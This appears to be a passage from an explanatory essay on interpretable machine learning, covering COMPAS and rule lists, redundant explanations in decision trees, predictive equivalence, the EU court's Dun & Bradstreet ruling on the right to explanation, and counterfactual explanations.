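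Rudin and colleagues also tried to reconstruct part of the formula. The documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum in which age has a fixed weight. If so, the lowest scores at each age should fall along a straight line, because they should belong to people with no earlier record and the lowest possible values on the subscales. Instead, the lowest score fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Because the formula is secret, they could not check whether their reconstruction was right.

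Rudin and colleagues used this result to challenge a finding by ProPublica. Larson and colleagues had reported there that black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues objected that this analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age, and that the score might not depend on race if the analysis allowed for a curve. The published regression used three age bands, not a straight line. But bands this wide may also miss a steep drop in scores among young adults, so the objection still has some force. If the formula had been public, both sides could have looked up the effect of age.

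Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison with CORELS is therefore good evidence against secrecy, but weaker evidence against complexity. The random forest in the same experiment is a better test of complexity, and it did not beat the three-rule list either.

Rudin also suggests that companies keep selling opaque models because they can charge for each use of a secret score, but not for three rules that a judge can memorize. She therefore proposes that the law could forbid opaque models in certain serious decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so they would at least have to try building one.

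### Where the argument is weaker

The Florida result may be largely due to poor features. If age and criminal record contain only a little information about future arrests, a three-rule list can use most of it, and a more complex model cannot do better. Angelino and colleagues write that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions. With richer data, the gap between simple and complex models could widen, so a tie at 66 percent accuracy is weak evidence that simple models would keep up on problems where the best models are right 95 percent of the time.

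Raw images and text are harder to handle with a short list of rules. A single pixel or letter means very little, so rules about pixels would be inaccurate and hard to interpret. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but argues that designers can still build some of it into a model without losing accuracy. One of Rudin's examples is a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine. Rudin says that an interpretable model would have revealed this. But the researchers noticed the problem while using an opaque network, so the example supports careful inspection as much as it supports interpretable models.

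Readable models can be less accurate on tabular data too. In Breiman's letter-recognition test, the single tree made more than three times as many errors as the forest. Rudin objects to using CART, a method from 1984, to represent all readable models, and a better tree might have narrowed the gap. On a smaller set of New York stop-and-frisk records, logistic regression and two more complex methods found a larger share of the weapons than CORELS did, but also wrongly flagged more people who had none. Which result is better depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a mistaken search.

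Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. Rudin has worked on many such problems, so this testimony is useful, but it is not a systematic survey. Rudin defines an interpretable model broadly, as one whose form makes it useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. Many models that no judge could follow might meet that definition, so Rudin's claim is easier to defend than the claim that a three-rule list will always be enough. Rudin also concedes that readable models can take more expert work and computing time to build.

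### Do people use simple models better?

A readable model might still be worth some loss of accuracy if it helped people make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied.

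The first experiment had 1,250 participants, randomly divided into five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden, and the fifth had no model. In the two-feature model, each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price and each square foot added $1,000. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

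People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, which is roughly what Lipton means by simulatability. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. Participants said they were more confident in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not affect their estimates.

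The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars to the predicted price. People who could see the model's weights corrected this overestimate less than people who could not, even though the weights showed that the bathrooms caused it. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

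Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the strange layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and showing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the weights made smaller corrections, as before, but the warning essentially eliminated this difference.

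A readable model can still help people find its errors. The researchers designed the traps by looking at the weights and noticing that the model overvalued bathrooms, which is the kind of inspection Rudin recommends. The participants were amateurs making quick estimates, and the model was a weighted sum, so judges using a rule list might behave differently. But a court that adopts a readable model cannot assume that its judges will notice when the model is wrong. Asking them for their own assessment first, or warning them about unusual cases, might help more than printing the rules beside each prediction.

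### Whether age should count

The 19-year-old man with no prior offenses can see from the first list that his age and sex determined his prediction, and that it would predict no arrest if he were 21 with the same record. He may still object that he cannot choose his age and that other young men's arrests are no reason to keep him in jail, and the list contains no answer to either objection.

Young people are more likely to be arrested again, so a court that ignored age would make more mistakes in predicting arrests. But this supports using age only if the court's aim is to predict arrests. When a judge is deciding how much punishment someone deserves, youth is often a reason for leniency, even though it can raise the defendant's risk score.

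Age also matters to the dispute about race. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. So neither removing race from a model nor replacing a secret formula with a very simple rule removes the disparity. Rudin and colleagues argue that people can debate the fairness of a transparent model more easily, which seems right. Critics can object to the first rule in the three-rule list and propose a version without it, but to criticize COMPAS they first have to guess how it uses age.

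Someone still has to decide how to use the predictions. CORELS counted every wrong prediction equally, whether it would keep a harmless person in jail or release someone who went on to commit a crime. The pneumonia project's rule learner had weighted one kind of error 30 times as heavily as the other, and a court might also want unequal weights. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are unsuitable for making policy because they leave out the consequences of these errors and do not identify causes. The study's data record who was charged with a new crime within two years, and cannot show whether a 19-year-old's age is an acceptable reason to detain him.

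## A decision tree whose path names more than its verdict needs

In the three-rule list, the rule that decides a case can hide other facts that would have been enough by themselves. A path through a decision tree can hide such facts too, and it can also include tests that made no difference to the verdict. Researchers who apply formal logic to explanation have worked out exactly when this happens. For a single tree, a computer can usually remove the unnecessary tests from a path in a fraction of a second. But there may be several equally correct reasons, and logic does not determine which one to report.

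### Three tests where two are enough

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a small tree from a textbook that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post in an online discussion:

```
Is the post short?
  no:  skip
  yes: Does it start a new thread?
         yes: read
         no:  Is the author known?
                yes: read
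                no:  skip
```

The user therefore reads a post if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author.

Suppose a known author writes a short follow-up. The program runs all three tests and predicts "read". The second test made no difference, because the post's length and author would have led to the same prediction if it had started a new thread. A trace explanation that lists all three tests accurately reports the run, but someone who sees "short, follow-up, known author, therefore read" might think that being a follow-up counted in the post's favor, which it never does in this tree.

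The misreading could do more harm in another of their examples, a tree for the Florida records from the COMPAS case. The tree predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offenses and no juvenile crimes will offend again. The path to that prediction has four tests: three or fewer priors, age 25 or under, no juvenile crimes, and two or three priors. People 25 or under with two or three priors get the same prediction whether or not they committed crimes as juveniles, but a printout of the path would list the clean juvenile record among the conditions for predicting a new offense.

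### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A program that is to find the facts that matter needs an exact definition of "enough". Let v be the input to explain, c its verdict, and κ(x) the model's verdict for any input x. A set S of features is enough for the verdict if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

In words, anything that agrees with v on the features in S gets the same verdict, whatever its other features are. S is a sufficient reason if this holds but would no longer hold if any one feature were removed from S. Izza and colleagues call such a set an abductive explanation, and it answers the question "Why this verdict?"

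A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another verdict?" A set C of features is enough to change the verdict if

there is an input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in C, and κ(x) ≠ c.

C is a contrastive explanation if, again, it cannot lose any feature. It lists only the features to change, while a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values. For the post tree this makes no difference, since every feature has just two values. The definitions give these results for four kinds of post:

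| Post | Verdict | Tests on the path | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short follow-up, known author | read | length, thread, author | length + author | length; author |
| Short new thread, known author | read | length, thread | length + thread; length + author | length; thread + author |
| Short follow-up, unknown author | skip | length, thread, author | thread + author | thread; author |
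| Long follow-up, unknown author | skip | length | length; thread + author | length + thread; length + author |

A sufficient reason is "smallest" only in the sense that nothing in it is superfluous. The long follow-up has one sufficient reason with a single feature and another with two, "follow-up" and "unknown author". The two-feature reason also counts as smallest because neither feature is enough alone.

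In the last two columns, every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of the same verdict. Otherwise, someone could change the verdict without changing any feature in the sufficient reason, which contradicts its definition. This relation can also be used to find sufficient reasons. For the short new post by a known author, a sufficient reason has to include length, to block the first way of changing the verdict, and either thread or author, to block the second. That gives exactly the two reasons in the table.

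### Freeing one feature at a time

Testing every possible set of features would take far too long for a large tree, but a program needs to try dropping each feature only once. This works because adding features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient. So if no single feature can be dropped from a set, no group of features can be dropped either.

Izza and colleagues' algorithm begins with the features on the path fixed at their current values and all other features free. It then frees one fixed feature and walks through the tree from the root. At a test on a fixed feature, it takes only the branch that matches the path. At a test on a free feature, it takes every branch. If it reaches a leaf with a different verdict, the feature mattered, so the algorithm fixes it again. Otherwise the feature stays free.

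For the short follow-up by a known author, the steps are:

1. Free the length. The walk can now take the "long" branch, which ends at "skip", so the program fixes the length again.
2. Free the thread. The walk goes through the "short" branch and then both ways at the thread test. A new thread leads to "read", and a follow-up leads to the author test, where the known author also leads to "read". No "skip" leaf is within reach, so the thread stays free.
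3. Free the author as well. The walk can now reach the leaf for short follow-ups by unknown authors, which says "skip", so the program fixes the author again.

Length and author remain. The program walks through the tree once per feature, so its running time is at most proportional to the number of features times the size of the tree.

Contrastive explanations are even easier to find. The program goes to each leaf with a different verdict and lists the features on which the input contradicts that leaf's path. The same post misses the first of the tree's two "skip" leaves only because it is short and the second only because its author is known, so the lists are "length" and "author". If one leaf's list contains everything in another's and more, the program discards the longer one. An input therefore has at most as many contrastive explanations as the tree has leaves with other verdicts.

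Finding the sufficient reason with the fewest features is much harder. Izza and colleagues cite a proof that this is NP-hard even for decision trees, as is finding the best tree. The quick algorithm guarantees that a reason contains no superfluous features, but a shorter one may exist.

### A path can be ten times too long, or a thousand

The post tree has at most one unnecessary test per path. Izza and colleagues show how much worse it can get with a rule that outputs "yes" if at least one of m conditions holds. For example, an insurer might refuse anyone with at least one of ten illnesses. A tree for this rule checks for the illnesses one at a time, in some order. It can stop at "refuse" as soon as it finds one, and otherwise continues until it reaches the tenth.

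An applicant who has only the tenth illness gets a path with ten tests, nine answered "no" and one "yes". The single "yes" is a sufficient reason. Reordering the illnesses changes which applicant gets the long path, but some applicant always does. With m conditions, that path is m times as long as the reason, so the ratio has no upper limit. This holds for every tree that reproduces the rule exactly, including the smallest.

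Even for the post rule, every tree contains an unnecessary test. "Read" has two sufficient reasons, "short and new" and "short and known author". In a tree without redundancy, every path to "read" would match one of them, and the tree would need both paths because each covers posts that the other does not. But a short new post by a known author satisfies both reasons, and it can follow only one path in a tree. In general, a tree is free of redundancy only if all its paths are sufficient reasons and no two of them overlap. Izza and colleagues argue that few functions allow this, so training is very unlikely to produce such a tree.

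### How common the problem is

Izza and colleagues measured how often this happens on 67 public data sets, using two tree-learning programs. One, from the company Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in those trees contained at least one unnecessary feature. For the other program, an older one called ITI, the average was 46.9 percent. In a few trees, the figure was more than 85 percent.

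Redundant tests were no less common in trees that had been proven optimal. The researchers examined six such trees published in other papers, including the Florida tree above. In five of them, more than half of the paths contained redundant tests. One, for tic-tac-toe, had a path with five tests when two were enough. The designers had optimized these trees for accuracy and small size, not for paths without redundancy, and for many functions every decision tree has some redundant tests.

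The same was true of trees that experts had chosen as clear teaching examples. Izza and colleagues list 24 from textbooks, surveys and other papers, the oldest from 1982, and every one has at least one path with an unnecessary test. The share of such paths in each tree ranges from 11 to 80 percent. The researchers do not present the list as a random sample, so it cannot show how common such trees are in textbooks generally.

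Paths in some large trees could be shortened far more. In a tree with 9,969 nodes, a path with 42 tests was reduced to between 10 and 14 features, depending on which sufficient reason the program found. In another tree, built from thyroid data, a path with 40 tests was reduced to 5 or 6 features. ITI's paths often test the same feature several times, so part of this reduction comes from merging repeated tests.

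Izza and colleagues conclude that if "interpretable" means having short explanations, decision trees are not interpretable and need explaining like other models. This seems too strong for small trees. In a tree with six levels, a redundant path often has just one or two unnecessary tests, and anyone can read six tests. But the path does not show which tests are unnecessary. A reader can find out by checking the other branches, but the path was supposed to save that work. A computer can do it quickly. For the trees from Interpretable AI's program, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, while training had taken 70 seconds.

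### Asking about the author first

Suppose the programmer swaps the last two questions:

```
Is the post short?
  no:  skip
  yes: Is the author known?
         yes: read
         no:  Does it start a new thread?
                yes: read
                no:  skip
```

This tree gives every post the same verdict as the original tree does. The short follow-up by a known author now takes two tests, both necessary. But the redundancy has moved to another path: a short new post by an unknown author now takes three tests instead of two, although its length and thread are enough to determine the verdict.

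A short new post by a known author is like the loan applicant with both a job and enough savings. Its path is "short, new thread, read" in the original tree and "short, known author, read" in the reordered one. Neither path contains an unnecessary test, so the algorithm above leaves both unchanged, and the reason a user hears depends on the order of the tests.

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call trees with identical verdicts predictively equivalent. They argue that a decision tree combines a classifier with a particular procedure for evaluating it. The training data can favor one classifier over another, but the order of the tests may be arbitrary. People who read a path as the reason for a verdict may therefore be giving meaning to part of the procedure that has no basis in the data.

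Statistics about the tree can also depend on the arbitrary order of its splits. A common measure, Gini importance, adds up how much each feature's splits reduce impurity. If all eight kinds of post are equally common, the thread scores 0.0625 and the author 0.125 in the original tree, so the author appears twice as important. In the reordered tree, the two scores are swapped. McTavish and colleagues demonstrate this with an even simpler rule that requires two facts to be true at once. They also trained three equivalent trees on a rule with ten relevant features and two irrelevant ones. The scores differed widely between trees, and some relevant features scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones. Measures that depend only on a model's verdicts, such as permutation importance, do not have this problem.

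### A form without an order

To get rid of the arbitrary order, McTavish and colleagues turn the tree into a logical formula. They collect all the paths that lead to "read" and join them with "or":

(short and new) or (short and follow-up and known author)

A simplification method from the 1950s, named after Quine and McCluskey, then removes whatever is superfluous:

(short and new) or (short and known author)

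The program does the same for "skip" and gets "long, or (follow-up and unknown author)". Both post trees produce this pair of formulas. The formulas give every complete input the same verdict as either tree, and each part joined by "or" is a sufficient reason that would no longer be sufficient if any condition were removed.

The shortest formula can still leave out a sufficient reason. Imagine a different user, who reads short posts if they start a new thread and long posts if the author is known. Those two cases describe the rule completely, so the shortest formula lists only them. But this user reads a post that starts a new thread and has a known author whatever its length, so "new thread and known author" is a third sufficient reason. When McTavish and colleagues need all the reasons, they use a longer formula that includes every one, the Blake canonical form. Equivalent trees have the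 same Blake canonical form, because the set of sufficient reasons depends only on the verdicts.

They first used the formulas to count duplicates. For four data sets, they generated the Rashomon set, meaning every tree with at most three levels whose score was close to the best. For the COMPAS data, the set contained an average of 12,785 trees. Many had a last question where both answers led to the same verdict, and removing those trees left 3,913. Only 2,135 of these differed from one another in at least one verdict. For a data set about shopping coupons, the corresponding numbers were 666, 136 and 55.

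Duplicates affect the result when researchers average a feature's importance over the whole set, because a classifier is counted once for every tree that expresses it. In a simulation where the true importance of three features was known, keeping one tree from each group of duplicates reduced the error by a little over a fifth for every feature. On the COMPAS data, the same correction shifted importance from age and juvenile crimes toward the number of prior offenses. Nobody knows the true importances there, so the shift shows only that duplicates had affected the result.

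The formulas also help when information is missing. If the program doesn't know whether a short post by a known author starts a new thread, it can't get past the second question of the original tree. The formula still gives the verdict "read", since "short and known author" is enough. McTavish and colleagues deleted each feature of each test case with a probability of 50 percent and tried to classify the cases with small CART trees. They could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases with the formulas as by following the paths, depending on the data set. Each verdict is the one the tree would have given with the complete data, so nobody has to guess the missing values.

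In a final experiment, each feature had a price, as a medical test does. Following the tree from the top means paying for features in the order the tree tests them. A learning program that could choose the order, and stop once it had a sufficient reason, reached the same verdicts at a lower average cost on all four data sets.

### A faster way to compare trees

In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) agree that duplicates are worth removing but object to the method, mainly because it can take exponential time. Even a modest tree may have an enormous number of sufficient reasons.

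Their example is a tree with seven yes-or-no features and an input for which all seven are "yes". The verdict changes if feature 7 changes, or if both features in one of the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6 change. A sufficient reason therefore consists of feature 7 and one feature from each pair. With two choices for each of the three pairs, there are eight sufficient reasons. Each additional pair adds six nodes to the tree but doubles the number of reasons. With 200 pairs, the tree has 1,203 nodes and a single verdict has 2²⁰⁰ sufficient reasons, too many for any computer to list.

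The effect appears long before that. The software that McTavish and colleagues used took about 46 minutes on a tree of this kind with 39 nodes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev stopped its run on one with 45 nodes after more than 41 hours.

They also point out that a rule may have several shortest formulas. If the software picked one of them for the first tree and another for the second, it would wrongly report that two equivalent trees differ. McTavish and colleagues had set two conditions to prevent this: the software sorts its intermediate results, and it always makes the same choices. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev grant that the method is correct if both conditions hold, but know of no formal guarantee that the second one does. McTavish and colleagues had inspected the code and tested its results, so this is a gap in the proof and not evidence of mistakes.

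Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's own method compares each path in one tree with every path in the other tree that has a different verdict, without needing a formula. If some input could follow both paths, the trees disagree about it and are not equivalent. They are equivalent if the paths in every such pair contradict each other. The two post trees have eight such pairs, and all eight contain contradictions. For example, the original path "short, new, read" contradicts "long, skip" on length and "short, unknown author, follow-up, skip" on the thread. The work grows only polynomially with the size of the trees, and a comparison involving a tree with 6,003 nodes took less than eight minutes.

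They designed their trees to be as hard as possible for the older method. McTavish and colleagues had mostly worked with trees of three levels, for which that method is fast enough, so the correction doesn't undermine their experiments. But it does limit what an explanation can provide. Finding one sufficient reason in a tree is easy, and so is checking whether two trees are equivalent, but a complete list of the reasons for one verdict may be too long to write down. Such a list would be the natural way to avoid depending on the order of the tests.

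### When the path is the better answer

A sufficient reason, particularly a short one, may give little help to a person who wants to know what to do next, because changing the features it names may not reverse the verdict. The tree predicts that the user will skip a long follow-up by an unknown author, and the shortest sufficient reason is that the post is long. If the author shortens the post, the tree still predicts "skip", because it makes the same prediction for a short follow-up by an unknown author. The contrastive explanations show that the author would need to shorten the post and also either start a new thread or become known.

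A sufficient reason can also be too narrow. By the definition above, the reason for the prediction about the 20-year-old in Florida is "two priors and age 20", which is correct but suggests that the exact numbers matter. Izza and colleagues therefore also define reasons that keep the path's ranges, in this case "two or three priors and age 25 or under". Even that is narrower than necessary, since the tree makes the same prediction for young people with more than three priors.

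The words "whatever the other features are" cover combinations that may never occur. If known authors only wrote short posts, "known author" would be enough for "read" in practice, but the definition would still require including the length. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that accepts rules about which inputs are possible, but those rules can't come from the tree, so someone has to supply them.

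State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) defend the path more directly in *REASONX*. The REASONX tool treats a tree's tests as mathematical constraints and lets users ask questions about them. It explains a verdict by reporting the conditions on the path. It merges repeated tests of the same quantity, so "above 0" and "above 5" become "above 5", but it doesn't remove tests that other branches make unnecessary.

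They rightly object that a verdict may have several sufficient reasons, which leaves it unclear which one to report. In one tree that Izza and colleagues examined, a single path with ten tests had 39 different sufficient reasons, each with two to four features. An explainer could choose among them to suit the listener, which would be consistent with Miller's findings, but a lender could also choose the one that makes the lender look best. Reporting the path settles the choice because there is only one path, but it doesn't justify the choice, since the reordered post tree shows that the path's uniqueness can be an accident of how somebody arranged the questions.

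State and colleagues also describe computing sufficient reasons as generally intractable. For ordinary trees, which test one feature at a time, an algorithm can find one sufficient reason quickly, but finding the one with the fewest features or listing them all is intractable. REASONX also handles trees whose tests combine features. State and colleagues give the example of a tree that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid by testing whether the room temperature plus the warmth from a heater lies between 0 and 100 degrees. The fast algorithm does not automatically carry over to such trees.

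Their strongest argument concerns incomplete inputs. Suppose the room is at −10 degrees and nobody has decided how high to set the heater. A sufficient reason has no verdict to guarantee yet. REASONX can still answer that the water will be liquid if the heater adds more than 10 and less than 110 degrees, and not otherwise. Someone who knows only that a post will be short can use the post tree to find what else would make the user read it. Sufficient reasons work for an incomplete input if the known facts already settle the verdict, which is how McTavish and colleagues dealt with missing data. When the facts don't settle it, the paths show how the verdict depends on the missing facts.

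### When many trees vote

Sufficient reasons can be much harder to compute for an ensemble than for a single tree. Suppose three trees decide by majority vote whether a post should be read. One votes "read" if the post is short, another if it starts a new thread, and the third if the author is known. A short post that starts a new thread and has a known author gets all three votes. Any two would have been enough, so there are three sufficient reasons: short and new thread, short and known author, new thread and known author. Each tree's path contains only one of these facts, which isn't enough for the verdict by itself.

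Finding these reasons is easy for three trees. In a large forest, the method of freeing one feature at a time becomes difficult because the program has to search for a different verdict. It can check each leaf of a single tree separately, but in a forest it has to find a combination of leaves, one from every tree, that a single input can reach and that produces a different majority. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

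A clever program can skip most of these, but probably not in every case, because the problem contains the satisfiability problem, a famous hard problem in computer science. In that problem, a computer gets a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and has to decide whether all of them can hold at once. Any such list can be turned into a forest in which each of the m conditions becomes a small tree that votes "yes" when the condition holds, and another m − 1 trees always vote "no". "Yes" wins only if all m conditions hold.

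When an input breaks one of the conditions, the forest's verdict is "no". If the conditions can never all hold, the verdict is "no" for every input, so the sufficient reason is the empty set. If they can all hold, the sufficient reason must contain at least one feature. A fast method for finding sufficient reasons in any forest, even one whose trees have only a handful of leaves each, would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

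A model can be hard to read and still be easy to explain in this sense. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list several other kinds of model for which a program can find a sufficient reason quickly. One is the naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities, a process Davis thought doctors would find impossible to follow. Another is the nearest-neighbor method, which compares a new case with stored ones.

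The search may also be manageable for some forests, even though it is hard in the worst case. Izza and colleagues cite earlier work that uses SAT solvers, programs built for the satisfiability problem that often succeed on very large practical examples. State and colleagues reduce the computation for ensembles and other opaque models by training a single tree to imitate the model and explaining that tree instead. They acknowledge that this works only if the imitation is close enough. Features that guarantee a verdict in the imitation may not guarantee it in the forest, and checking whether they do requires solving the same hard problem.

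## The Dun &amp; Bradstreet judgment: why a list of steps was not enough

A decision tree's result can have dozens of equally correct reasons, so a company explaining a refusal has to choose which to give the applicant. In February 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled on what a credit-scoring company must tell an applicant who has been refused. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and suggested telling the applicant how the result would have changed if their data had been different.

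### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores. The assessment rated her as not creditworthy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that it could keep the rest of its method secret. As the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the information the company had already given CK made it harder to understand why she had been refused. Her score suggested very good credit,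 and the company said only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused, saying the company had already done its duty. She then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to decide what the company must hand over and appointed an expert to help.

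### The expert's list and the Court's answer

The expert thought CK should receive at least the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex, and the mathematical formula. She should also receive the value she had been given for each factor and the exact intervals within which different data earned the same value. The company would add a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. CK could then have recalculated her own score and looked for signs that the company had applied some other rule. The Vienna court believed that nothing less would expose a false explanation, and it had good reason to suspect one. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

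The GDPR lets people respond to an automated decision and contest it. The Court reasoned that they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision, so it recognized "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because both are too hard to take in. A company cannot refuse to explain its calculations because they are too complex. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand how it used them. The Court said that, for a profile like CK's, the Vienna judges could find it enough to tell her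 how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The Court requires both less and more than the expert wanted. CK has a right to her data in any case, under another part of the same article. The formula and the intervals would not count as an explanation by themselves, although the Court did not forbid a company to add them to a readable one. But the company must also turn the calculation into an account that a layperson can follow, a task the expert's list left to CK.

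The Court's objection to lists of steps concerns only their length and difficulty, whereas Davis and Clancey found that even a short, readable replay of MYCIN's rules could leave out the reason for them. The path "no stable job, savings below 5,000 dollars, refuse" describes every step, and any applicant can follow it. A lender with a tree that small could plausibly argue that the path satisfies the judgment. If the applicant replied that the path did not help her contest the refusal, a court would have to decide how much weight to give the purpose of helping applicants contest decisions when the explanation is already clear.

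The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful, so a clear account of the wrong calculation is not enough. If the operator had received a different profile from the one CK saw, the company would have to give CK the real one and explain why they differed. But CK could not tell from a short explanation whether it was right, which is why the expert had wanted the formula and the other scores.

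The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the Court rejected that blanket exclusion. Officials who see the formula could also notice that an explanation misdescribes it, but the Court did not ask them to audit the score.

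### One score explained three ways

Suppose a phone company scores applicants on four features. Every applicant starts with 400 points and needs 450 for a contract. Each completed year at the current address adds 15 points, and each completed year since the applicant opened a first bank account adds 10. Each late payment in the past three years subtracts 60 points, and each credit application in the past year subtracts 20.

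One applicant has lived at her address for two years and opened her first account six years ago. She has made one late payment, a few months ago, and one recent application for credit. Her score is 410, so the company refuses her. It could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

| Form | What the company sends her |
|---|---|
| Formula | Score = 400 + 15 × years at address + 10 × years since first account − 60 × late payments − 20 × applications; contract at 450 or more |
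| List of steps | Start at 400; add 30 for the address, making 430; add 60 for the account, making 490; subtract 60 for the late payment, making 430; subtract 20 for the application, making 410; compare with 450; refuse |
| Counterfactual explanation | Without the late payment, you would have scored 470 and received the contract |

With the formula, she can work out the result for any set of data, including her neighbor's. She can also object to the rule, for instance by asking why one late payment cancels out four years at the same address. But she has to do the arithmetic, and a formula with hundreds of terms would be too long for her to work through.

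The list of steps is the best of the three for checking the company's work. If the company has recorded two years at her address when she has lived there for six, she will see the mistake. She can also see that the late payment lost her the most points. But the list covers only her own values, so it shows that two years earned 30 points but not what a third year would earn. She therefore can't use it to work out how to reach 450.

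She can see from the counterfactual explanation, without doing any arithmetic, that she would have got the contract if not for the late payment. If the payment was recorded as late by mistake, she has what she needs to contest the refusal, but if it was late, she cannot change that. She also learns nothing about her address, even though an error there could have led to a refusal too.

This formula is short enough that the company could send all three. Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA, now offers consumers a score of this general kind, which runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria. It advertises the score as the world's first completely transparent one. The federation of German consumer organizations, vzbv (2026), examined cases that people had brought to its advice centers between March and May 2026. Some of these people reported that their scores had dropped sharply when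 the system changed, although they had not changed their behavior. Such complaints can't show how common these drops are. But a customer who can add up her points under the new table may still want to know why the agency changed the table, and her points don't explain that.

### The case for counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion about varying the data closely resembles a proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. In their standard example, a person was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have been offered one on £45,000. Earlier that year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Court has now rejected that reading, but the kind of explanation Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended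 fits its ruling well.

They wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result next time. They argued that a counterfactual explanation can serve all three aims without anyone having to understand how the model works. It therefore works for a neural network as well as for a tree, and a company can provide it without publishing its formula. It is also contrastive, as Miller found people expect explanations to be.

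To find such an explanation, a computer searches for a changed input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed data, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second, d, measures how far the changed data are from the real data. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The resulting x′ gets the desired result with as little change as possible.

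Features come in different units, so someone has to define "little change". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies among people, using the median distance from the median, and add up the results. The refused phone customer would have reached 450 points with three more years at her address, or with four more years since her first account. Measured in years, the first change is smaller. But if the typical variation is 4 years for time at an address and 8 years for time since a first account, the distances are 3/4 = 0.75 and 4/8 = 0.5, so the program would report the account instead. Both statements are true, and which one she is given depends on how distance is defined.

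### Many true answers and no defense of the rule

The customer's refusal thus has at least three counterfactual explanations that change a single feature: no late payment, five years at her address, or ten years since her first account. Others change several features at once. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend giving people several different ones, partly because nobody knows in advance which change a person can make. But the company normally chooses which explanations to give. As with a decision tree's sufficient reasons, it can pick whichever suits it, such as one that steers customers toward something it sells.

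Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that changing a feature in a model differs from acting in the world, where one action can change several features together. If the phone customer waits a year without moving, missing a payment or applying for more credit, her address earns 15 more points, her account earns 10 more, and her recent application no longer counts. That brings her to 455. The explanation about her address would have led her to expect a three-year wait. The company might also replace its scoring rule before she returns, and then even a correct explanation of the old rule would be a poor guide. The company could promise to honor the explanation for a fixed period, but the explanation does not commit it to doing so.

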